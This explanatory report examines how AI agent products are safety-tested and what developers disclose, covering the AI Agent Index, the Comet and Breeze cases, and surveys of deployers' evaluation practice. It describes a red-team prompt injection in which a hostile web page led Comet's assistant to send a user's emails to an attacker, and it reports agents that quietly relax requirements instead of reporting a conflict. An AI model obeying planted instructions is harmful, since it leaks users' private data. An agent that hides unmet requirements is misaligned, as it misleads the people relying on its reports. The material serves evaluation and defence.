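Eight of the fields concern safety. They cover guardrails, sandboxing (isolating the agent from other systems), the risks the developer evaluated, its internal results, outside testing, benchmark scores, rewards for people who report flaws, and known incidents. Across the 30 products, 135 of the 240 entries for these fields were empty.

| Type of product | Products | Empty safety fields | Share empty | Average per product |
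|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | 42 of 96 | 44% | 3.5 of 8 |
| Browser | 5 | 24 of 40 | 60% | 4.8 of 8 |
| Enterprise | 13 | 69 of 104 | 66% | 5.3 of 8 |
| All | 30 | 135 of 240 | 56% | 4.5 of 8 |

Chat products clearly disclosed the most. The order of browser and enterprise agents is less certain, since an earlier count in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* put them at 64% and 63% respectively. There are only five browser products, so a single field changes their figure by 2.5 percentage points.

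The total also counts empty incident fields, which may only mean that a product has had no incidents. The AI Agent Index records incidents or reported security concerns for eight of the 30 products, so at most 22 incident fields are empty. Without the incident field, at least 113 of the remaining 210 fields, or 54%, are still empty.

Developers disclosed least about their internal safety testing. For 25 of the 30 products, they disclosed no internal safety results, and for 23 there was no information on third-party testing. Nine products had published scores on capability benchmarks. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, developers disclosed a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of the 13 products with especially high autonomy.

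Staufer and colleagues credit the same four agents with agent-specific system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. That count is generous, because elsewhere in the paper they describe only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as having a dedicated card. Their entry for Claude Code relies on the system card for the model Claude Opus 4.5, which has a section on the misuse of agents. That section is relevant, but it does not evaluate Claude Code with its own permissions and settings.

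All four cards came from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, which make ten of the 30 products. So at the end of 2025, the practice of publishing safety evaluations of whole agents had hardly spread beyond these three leading model developers, at least among prominent general-purpose products.

### Why testing the model does not test the product

A model can behave differently inside a product even when its weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared scientific agents with the models they were built on and found that safety could change in this way. The agents were not uniformly worse at answering scientific questions, so a test of ability might not have revealed the difference. The researchers do not yet know which parts of the scaffold caused the change in safety.

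Better models may not solve this problem. In *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, the choice of scaffold affected the safety of stronger models more than that of weaker ones. The same task could lead to harm in one scaffold but not in another.

The scaffold can also change which model looks best. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely different scaffolds agreed when they ranked the same models on the same tasks. Agreement was 0.85 on a hard version of CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, but only 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark. That lower figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from almost zero to 0.58. Still, a company that picks a model for its browser agent from a public ranking may find that another model works better in its own scaffold.

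Model tests are still useful. In *V³AST-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both passed 97.2% of the capability tasks inside the same Codex scaffold, but the success rates of attacks on them differed by 39 percentage points, which gives a product maker good reason to want the safer model. Most of the 30 products use GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so finding a fault in one of those models can help many product makers at once, though each maker still has to test what it adds to the model.

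### Who controls Comet and Breeze

Many decisions about an agent product are made after the model developer's tests, as with Perplexity's Comet, a browser with a built-in assistant, and HubSpot's Breeze, a set of agents for sales, marketing and support.

| | Comet | Breeze |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | Perplexity | HubSpot, which can also replace it later |
| Tools | Perplexity | HubSpot and outside developers, with the customer choosing among them |
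| Private data within reach | Accounts the user has logged in to | Records and documents the customer makes available |
| Human approval | The user can stop the agent but has little chance to steer it | On by default, but automatically triggered agents can run without it |
| Who can test the finished agent | Perplexity | The customer, and HubSpot for its standard agents |

Perplexity hired the security company Trail of Bits to attack its Comet browser before the browser's launch in July 2025. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes how the testers built web pages containing hostile instructions. When a user asked Comet's assistant to summarise one of these pages, the assistant could open the user's Gmail account and send the user's emails to the testers' server.

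The attack needed a model that followed the planted instructions, a tool for opening other pages, and a browser in which the user had already logged in to Gmail. The model's developer could have measured how often the model follows such instructions in general, but it could not have tested Comet's combination of tools and access, because Perplexity put that together. Trail of Bits started with the product, mapping how data could move between the user's computer and Perplexity's servers and then looking for ways to exploit those paths.

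Responsibility is harder to assign for Breeze. HubSpot provides templates, and a business fills in the instructions and decides when the agent should act. HubSpot also lets developers create their own tools for its agents. If a customer could switch ten optional tools on or off, there would be

2^10 = 1,024

possible combinations, before anyone had written a word of instructions. HubSpot cannot test every agent that its customers might build. It can test its standard agents with their default settings, and each customer can test the combination it actually uses.

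The customer's test can also go out of date without the customer changing anything. Digital Applied, a marketing agency, reports that HubSpot automatically moved existing agents in Breeze Studio, its tool for customising agents, from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 by January 12, 2026. A business that tested its agent in December would have been running a different model a month later. The new model may well have been better on average, but the business would have had to rerun its tests to know whether the agent now did its particular job better. HubSpot left some of its main agents, including the one for customer service, on their existing models.

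G2, a software-review company, ran an outside test of that customer-service agent and reported the results in *HubSpot Breeze Customer Agent*. The agent passed an average of 18.5 out of 50 standard tasks over four runs. G2 scored its answers at 83% for accuracy and 69% for compliance with policy, so an answer could be accurate and still break the rules the agent was supposed to follow. A model judged compliance, and the scores might be quite different with another customer's instructions and help articles. Still, these results are closer to what a buyer needs to know than the underlying model's score on a general benchmark.

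### What a SOC 2 report establishes

Makers of enterprise products often offer security certificates where a buyer might expect agent evaluations. The most familiar is SOC 2, which is strictly an independent accountant's report, not a certificate. It covers a service company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, related matters such as confidentiality and privacy. A Type I report assesses the design of these controls on a given date, while a Type II report also assesses whether they worked over a period, often several months.

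Staufer and colleagues found some documented security or compliance standard for 25 of the 30 products. Since 25 also had no disclosed internal safety results, at least

25 + 25 − 30 = 20

products had the first without the second.

A good SOC 2 report can give a buyer evidence that a company limits its employees' access to customer data, records who used that access and deals with reported flaws. An agent from a company that does these things badly would be a poor choice however well the model scored. But a SOC 2 report doesn't normally measure how often an agent completes a task, exceeds its instructions or follows instructions from a hostile web page.

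The AI Agent Index's entry for Perplexity's Comet lists SOC 2 among the product's standards. In an attack that Trail of Bits demonstrated, the assistant reached the user's emails through the user's own login, so the emails would have reached the attacker even if Perplexity had perfectly restricted its employees' access and encrypted all its stored data.

HubSpot's *Breeze Agents* page similarly lists recognised risk frameworks. It names the same three for each of the 14 agents it covers, one from NIST and two from OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security. These frameworks help a company decide which risks to consider, but the page gives no test results showing how well any of the agents handles those risks.

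The ISO 42001 standard is more relevant because it covers how an organisation manages AI. Certification can show that a company has a process for finding and reducing AI risks, but it does not set a maximum failure rate for agents. Salesforce (2026) directs customers to its ISO 42001 documents, model cards and a testing centre for Agentforce, its agent platform. The testing centre could be the most useful of these to customers because they can use it to examine the agents they have built.

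Penetration tests, in which a company pays security specialists to try to break into its systems, come closer to an agent evaluation. Salesforce's *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary* (2026) for Agentforce, updated in November, states that it "does not contain details of vulnerabilities or findings". The summary shows that a test took place and what the testers examined, but not whether they broke in.

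The value of a penetration test also depends on what the testers looked for. Packetlabs, which tests HubSpot's systems, says HubSpot's main aims are protecting customer data and controlling access. Those aims matter for agents too, but they do not necessarily include testing whether a customer's message can misdirect one. Adversa AI's *HubSpot Breeze Agent Security Risks* reports that Packetlabs found a low overall risk in Breeze but that HubSpot had not completely fixed its vulnerability to prompt injection. This account is second-hand, since Adversa is a security vendor working from documents. If it is accurate, it would help a buyer decide which messages and documents to let the agent read, which none of HubSpot's certificates could do.

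### Does silence mean that nobody tested?

Staufer and colleagues found no third-party testing of Comet, although Trail of Bits had audited it in April 2025. Trail of Bits did not publish its account until February 20, 2026, the same day that the University of Cambridge announced the Index's findings. "None found" accurately described the public record at the cutoff, but it did not mean that nobody had tested Comet.

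Developers could have told the researchers about such tests when they received their draft entries. The researchers keep that correspondence confidential, so it is unclear whether Perplexity replied. Few developers responded, and the response period included the end-of-year holidays, so it is also unknown how many others had tests they did not mention. The counts of 25 and 23 therefore reliably measure what a buyer could find out, but they are only an upper limit on how many products had gone without these tests.

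An undisclosed test can still protect users. Perplexity's security lead says the audit helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". But researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, found another prompt-injection vulnerability in Comet later in 2025. Trail of Bits gives no success rates for its attacks and no results from a retest after the fixes, so outsiders cannot tell how much safer Comet became.

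The choice of products also limits the findings. Large companies have more money to spend on testing and face more pressure to publish, so smaller products may well disclose less than the 30 in the Index. Products that only write code could disclose more, because they are easier to test. Staufer and colleagues excluded them, which left out GitHub Copilot, one of the best-known agent products. They also excluded agents that companies use only internally. Although 25 of the 30 products had no published safety results, the share among all agent products could be different.

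Comparing the new edition with the previous one reveals little about whether disclosure is improving. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Agent Index*, also found plenty of information about what agents could do and little about safety. That edition covered 67 systems, including some from academic groups, and the new one has stricter criteria. The researchers kept only nine fields unchanged, deleted eight, added 16 and derived another 16 from old ones. A change in the percentages could therefore come entirely from the change in method.

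Disclosure has improved somewhat since the cutoff, mostly at companies that already published the most. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra includes thousands of replayed tasks from Codex, and the company has tested its dots agents as complete products. Comet now has a public outside audit with named testers and specific findings. Disclosure has improved much less at HubSpot and Salesforce. HubSpot's "AI Model Cards" page, organised by product and use, describes the models that power its features but not how its finished agents performed in tests. Salesforce's November summary confirms that Agentforce had a recent security test but doesn't include the results. A business choosing between the two platforms therefore still has to ask for the evidence privately or test the agents itself.

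## How ordinary companies test the agents they deploy

Companies that deploy agents mostly test them by having people check the results. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, which first appeared in December 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) used 20 interviews and an online survey to ask engineers who build such agents how they test them. Seventeen of the 20 interviewed teams had written their own scaffold, so the model developer's tests could not have covered the finished agent.

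### Who answered which question

The researchers found the first teams through professional contacts at large technology companies, then looked for teams in other industries and at smaller firms. Three-quarters of the teams still came from late-stage or mature organisations. The agents' work included preparing insurance approvals, answering HR questions and diagnosing faults in computer systems. Fourteen agents were in full production and six were in pilots.

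The researchers recruited survey respondents at agent conferences, through an online course and on social media between July and October 2025. They received 306 responses, 86 of them about an agent in production or a pilot. Every question was optional, and the evaluation questions came after a point where respondents could stop, so only 31 of the 86 answered them.

| Question | Who answered | Result |
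|---|---|---|
| Does the team have a benchmark, meaning a curated set of tasks with expected outputs? | 20 interviewed teams | 75% did not |
| How many steps can the agent take before it needs a user's input? | 60 survey respondents | Ten or fewer for 68%, including four or fewer for 47% |
| Has the team compared the agent with a non-agentic alternative, such as existing software or staff? | 31 survey respondents | 39% had |
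| Which methods give the team confidence in the agent's output? | 31 survey respondents, who could choose several | Human checks 74%, model graders 52%, fixed rules 42% |

The 15 teams without a benchmark relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. An A/B test gives some users the new version and others the old one, then compares the results. On the third question, 26% said no real alternative existed, which leaves about a third who might have had one but had not formally compared it. Interviewed teams said the old process often mixed people, software and documents, which made it hard to measure.

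These percentages come from only 31 respondents. The 39% represents 12 of them, with a 95% interval of 24% to 56%, and the interval for the 74% who use human checks is 57% to 86%. Both intervals assume a random sample, but people who attend agent conferences probably test more than most. Pan and colleagues say their results should not be treated as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) cites the 74% alongside the full count of 306 practitioners, which makes the sample look about ten times larger than it was.

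Respondents reported which methods "currently integrated into your system" gave them confidence in its quality. According to the study's abstract, 74% "depend primarily" on human evaluation, but their answers show only that they used it. Human evaluation here also includes approving each of the agent's suggestions during normal work, as engineers do at one interviewed company. That is a useful safeguard, but it measures the agent's reliability only if somebody records how often the engineers reject a suggestion.

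Few respondents trusted a model to grade alone. Of the 16 who used model graders, 12 combined them with human checks.

### From approved examples to a gradual release

Interviewed teams in HR, infrastructure and data analysis built tests in much the same way. They started with a golden set, a collection of questions and expert-approved answers, and added examples from real use. Most of the interviewed teams, however, had no benchmark, which by the study's definition includes a golden set.

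Suppose a company has an agent that answers employees' questions about leave and expenses and files their requests. HR specialists first approve answers to 100 common questions. During a pilot, the team saves every conversation in which an employee complained or a specialist corrected the agent. The specialists write down what the agent should have done, and after three months the test set has 160 examples.

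When the company then wants to switch to a new model, the team runs the old and new versions on all 160 examples. Ordinary code checks whatever has a definite answer, such as whether the agent requested the right dates. The Information's *How Companies Are Using Old-School Software to Grade AI Agents* describes businesses turning to such checks as agents take on longer tasks. A second model grades the rest and gives its confidence in each grade. Specialists review the low-confidence grades, plus a random sample of the others to catch grades that are confident but wrong. Two of the interviewed teams check their agents' responses this way.

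If the new version does at least as well as the old one, the company sends it 5% of requests, or 100 a day, and increases the share if nothing goes wrong. This stage can reveal faults that the golden set missed. Suppose the new version mishandles one request in 200 that the old version would have got right. If the examples resemble real requests, the chance that the set contains at least one such case is

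1 − 0.995^160 ≈ 0.55,

or 55%. After a week of gradual release, the chance that the fault has occurred at least once is 97%. But somebody has to notice it. If employees report only one error in ten, the chance of even one report that week is about 30%.

Real users also behave in ways a team may not expect. 8th Light's *Production is the New Prototype* (2026), a consultancy's notes from a conference, reports that the ride-hailing company Lyft tested an agent on simulated customers who were too polite and patient and gave too much detail. Real riders answered in one or two words, and the agent did poorly after release. Lyft then trained a model on riders' messages to make the simulation more realistic. According to the same notes, compliance staff at the financial company Chime help write the evaluations, so engineers learn of a legal problem within hours instead of just before release.

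The whole procedure is good at catching some problems and nearly blind to others.

| Problem | Does the procedure catch it? |
|---|---|
| The new model gets a familiar question wrong | Usually, from the golden set |
| Users phrase requests in unexpected ways | Usually, during gradual release |
| A mistake becomes costly only months later | Often too late |
| A request is impossible to fulfil, and the agent pretends otherwise | Only if the set includes impossible requests |
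| A document contains hostile instructions | Only if someone writes attacks to test for this |
| The agent opens files it does not need or hides a failed step | Only if someone checks its actions as well as its answer |

Mistakes by AI agents that do insurance work are hard to test for because they may come to light only later, through financial losses or delayed approvals. It is easier to test how agents handle impossible requests, which they often mishandle. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 94 tasks from seven companies. When a purchasing task had no solution that met every requirement, in most responses the agent relaxed a requirement without saying so and offered a "best effort" instead of reporting the conflict. A golden set that contains only questions with good answers would not reveal this, but a team could add ten impossible ones in an afternoon.

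### What newer surveys add

LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* has a much larger sample, but LangChain sells tools for evaluating agents. Its public survey in late 2025 received 1,340 responses, 63% of them from the technology industry and about half from companies with fewer than 100 people. In the survey, 52% of organisations ran evaluations on test sets, and 37% evaluated agents during real use. Among respondents with agents in production, 23% did not evaluate them at all.

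Recording what an agent does is more common than evaluating it. In the same group, 94% had some way of observing their agents, so at most 6% had none. At least

22.8 − 6 = 16.8%

therefore kept records of their agents' work without running any evaluation. These companies already have the raw material for a golden set. LangChain does not give the exact wording of its questions, so some of those who said they evaluated may have meant an occasional look at a few outputs.

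*AlphaEval* also reports a survey, conducted between December 2025 and January 2026, of 27 companies that make AI products, all connected with one start-up accelerator. Seven had no explicit criteria for evaluation, and only three had structured test sets with automated grading. At 19, developers did the testing as a side task. Seventeen reported low confidence after each update that the new version was better, and two reported none. The published answer categories link low confidence to a lack of reliable evaluation, so respondents who were unsure for another reason may have had no suitable answer.

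Larger companies may not be much further ahead. Deccan Chronicle's *57% of Enterprises Deploy GenAI, but Just 15% Have Purpose-Built AI Testing* (2026) reports on a November survey of 101 quality and technology leaders in the US. Only 15% had a testing approach designed for AI, and 37% of the companies running AI in production had no named function accountable for its quality. The survey covers generative AI in general, not just agents. QualiZeal, which produced the survey with HFS Research, sells software testing and so has an interest in the first result. That interest is a weaker reason to doubt the second result, because a company can put someone in charge of AI quality without buying a special product.

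Official statistics are of little help so far. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (Grundy, Breaux and Khatiwoda, 2026) describes a supplement to a US Census Bureau business survey that asks about training, changes to workflows, new investment and reasons for not using AI. The answers can show which companies use AI and how their work has changed, but not how they test it.

None of these surveys reports how many companies test whether their agents deceive users or exceed their instructions. *Measuring Agents in Production* included "red teaming" (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) as an answer in its questionnaire, but the published results combine it with other methods. Most companies that "use evaluations" probably check only whether their agents' answers are accurate, since the interviewed teams put quality ahead of security. Of the 27 start-ups, 16 named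 unstable output as a main technical challenge and only four named safety or compliance.

### Too little capacity, or less to test?

Frontier developers run many tests that ordinary companies don't, and some of that difference is sensible. A company whose agent answers employees' questions about leave has no reason to test whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon. The model's developer is better placed to do that.

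Companies can also make an agent less dangerous by restricting it. Six of the interviewed teams let their agents read information but not change anything, and three kept them in isolated or simulated environments. About half of the surveyed agents served the company's own employees, who can more easily spot and correct a mistake. If an engineer has to approve every repair, a bad suggestion may waste only the time it takes to reject it.

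But companies often impose these limits because they cannot test the agent well enough to remove them. In seven of the 20 case studies, teams had to rely on expert review while they built a test set, because their evaluations were incomplete. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* similarly argues that companies restrict agents because the models are not yet reliable enough to work alone for long. The narrower risk is therefore partly a result of the lack of testing and cannot fully explain it.

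Restrictions also protect less against attacks than against ordinary mistakes. An agent that cannot change a record can still reveal it, and 69% of the surveyed agents retrieved confidential or sensitive data. The attack on Perplexity's Comet browser only required the assistant to read the user's emails and open a web page. One interviewed team gave its agent the same permissions as the user it was helping, but found that the agent could bypass them when tools or documents had conflicting settings. A company can reasonably skip prompt-injection tests if its agent reads only material that outsiders cannot alter or has no way to send information out, but not just because the agent's task is narrow.

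Human approval also becomes less practical as agents take on longer jobs. An agent that stops for approval every ten steps would need 30 approvals for a 300-step task. Twenty such tasks a day would need 600 approvals, or ten hours of work at a minute each. Participants in AI roundtables summarised by the Bank of England (2026) thought agents challenged the idea of keeping a "human-in-the-loop". Several wanted risk management to put more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system can do.

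*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on an August survey by the technology publication VentureBeat. Among respondents whose organisations deployed autonomous agents, 56% already allowed certain changes to live systems based on automated evaluations alone, without human review, or were working to allow them within a year. The fall from 75% in July could reflect different respondents as well as a change of mind, and the question combines companies that already do this with those that only plan to. When a company removes human review, the quality of its evaluations matters far more than it did for most of the agents in the 2025 study.

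There is also good evidence that companies lack the time and skills. In *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, Marshall (2026) reports on VentureBeat's October survey, which asked people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees whether their company had replaced the model in a live AI system in the past year while keeping the surrounding application. Of the 47% who said yes, 70% needed at least a few weeks of engineering beyond changing the model. Not all of that work is testing, but a team without a good test set will take longer to find out what the new model has broken. One team in the 2025 study kept older models running alongside newer ones because upgrades could disrupt its agent's work.

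Singapore's government is addressing the shortage of expertise directly. In early 2025, the AI Verify Foundation and the country's media and technology regulator paired 17 companies that deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. According to EDB Singapore, the government's economic development agency, the organisers found that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. The programme has since grown to cover agents, and the AI Verify Foundation (2026) describes a new scheme to recognise competent testers and help companies find them.

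Most deployers have good reason not to test for dangerous capabilities, because their agents pose narrower risks. But a company needs a reliable way to compare two versions of its own agent, however modest the agent's job is. Many companies don't have one, and a lack of time, skills and tools explains this better than narrower risk does.

### Would automated evaluation close the gap?

If companies mainly lack the time and skill to write evaluations, they could have an agent write them. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to do this at AWS AI Labs, part of Amazon's cloud business. The system, EvalAgent, is a coding assistant with added templates, instructions for designing an evaluation, and access to current software documentation. It reads an agent's source code and records of its past runs, decides what to measure, writes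 the grading code and reports the results.

The researchers tested it on 20 agents, with two requests for each. One was simply to evaluate the agent, and the other specified what to measure. An attempt succeeded if the evaluation code ran the first time and produced meaningful results. All the methods below used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Method | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| One prompt to a model, without tools | 7 of 40 (17.5%) |
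| Coding assistant with the source code only | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Coding assistant with source code and run records | 14 of 40 (35%) |
| The same, but planning first | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| EvalAgent | 26 of 40 (65%) |

The paper's headline improvement, from 17.5% to 65%, is over a single prompt, although a company would be more likely to use a coding assistant. An assistant that was given only the source code did almost as well as EvalAgent, but the researchers say some of the assistant's evaluations ran on stand-in test data instead of the agent's real behaviour. The fairest comparison is with the assistant that had the same information as EvalAgent and also planned first. EvalAgent succeeded more than twice as often, and human experts preferred its evaluations 79.5% of the time.

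The added instructions also made the tests more sensible. Without them, the assistant often just counted keywords. In one case, it graded travel plans by searching for 30 action words, so "the museum was closed" received as much credit as a detailed plan for a visit.

About a third of EvalAgent's evaluations still needed a person to fix them, but this will probably improve quickly. Nine of the 14 failures came from the same small coding mistake, and correcting it would raise the success rate to an estimated 87.5%. Models much stronger than Sonnet 4.5 are also available now.

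However, the 20 agents were mostly small, averaging about three tools each, and one played noughts and crosses. More importantly, an evaluation could count as successful even if its grades were wrong. Writing the code is also only part of the work. HR specialists would still have to decide the correct answer to an unusual leave request. Two of the teams described in *Measuring Agents in Production*, in insurance and in diagnosing system faults, spent months collecting and labelling examples, and faster coding would save them little of that time. EvalAgent also works from past runs, so its tests may not cover misconduct that the agent has not yet shown.

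*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) adds that an evaluation measures how an agent behaves under test but does not show whether the results justify deploying it for a particular use. Someone at the company has to set the acceptable failure rate and take responsibility for it, which is difficult if nobody is in charge of AI quality.

Automation could help more with prompt injection. An evaluator does not need to know a company's leave policy to check whether an employee's address reached a stranger, and a model can write thousands of hostile documents cheaply. A platform such as HubSpot or Salesforce could offer customers a ready-made set of attacks to run against their own agents, with those agents' tools and permissions switched on. Customers would then need much less expertise to test for one of the most serious problems a golden set misses.
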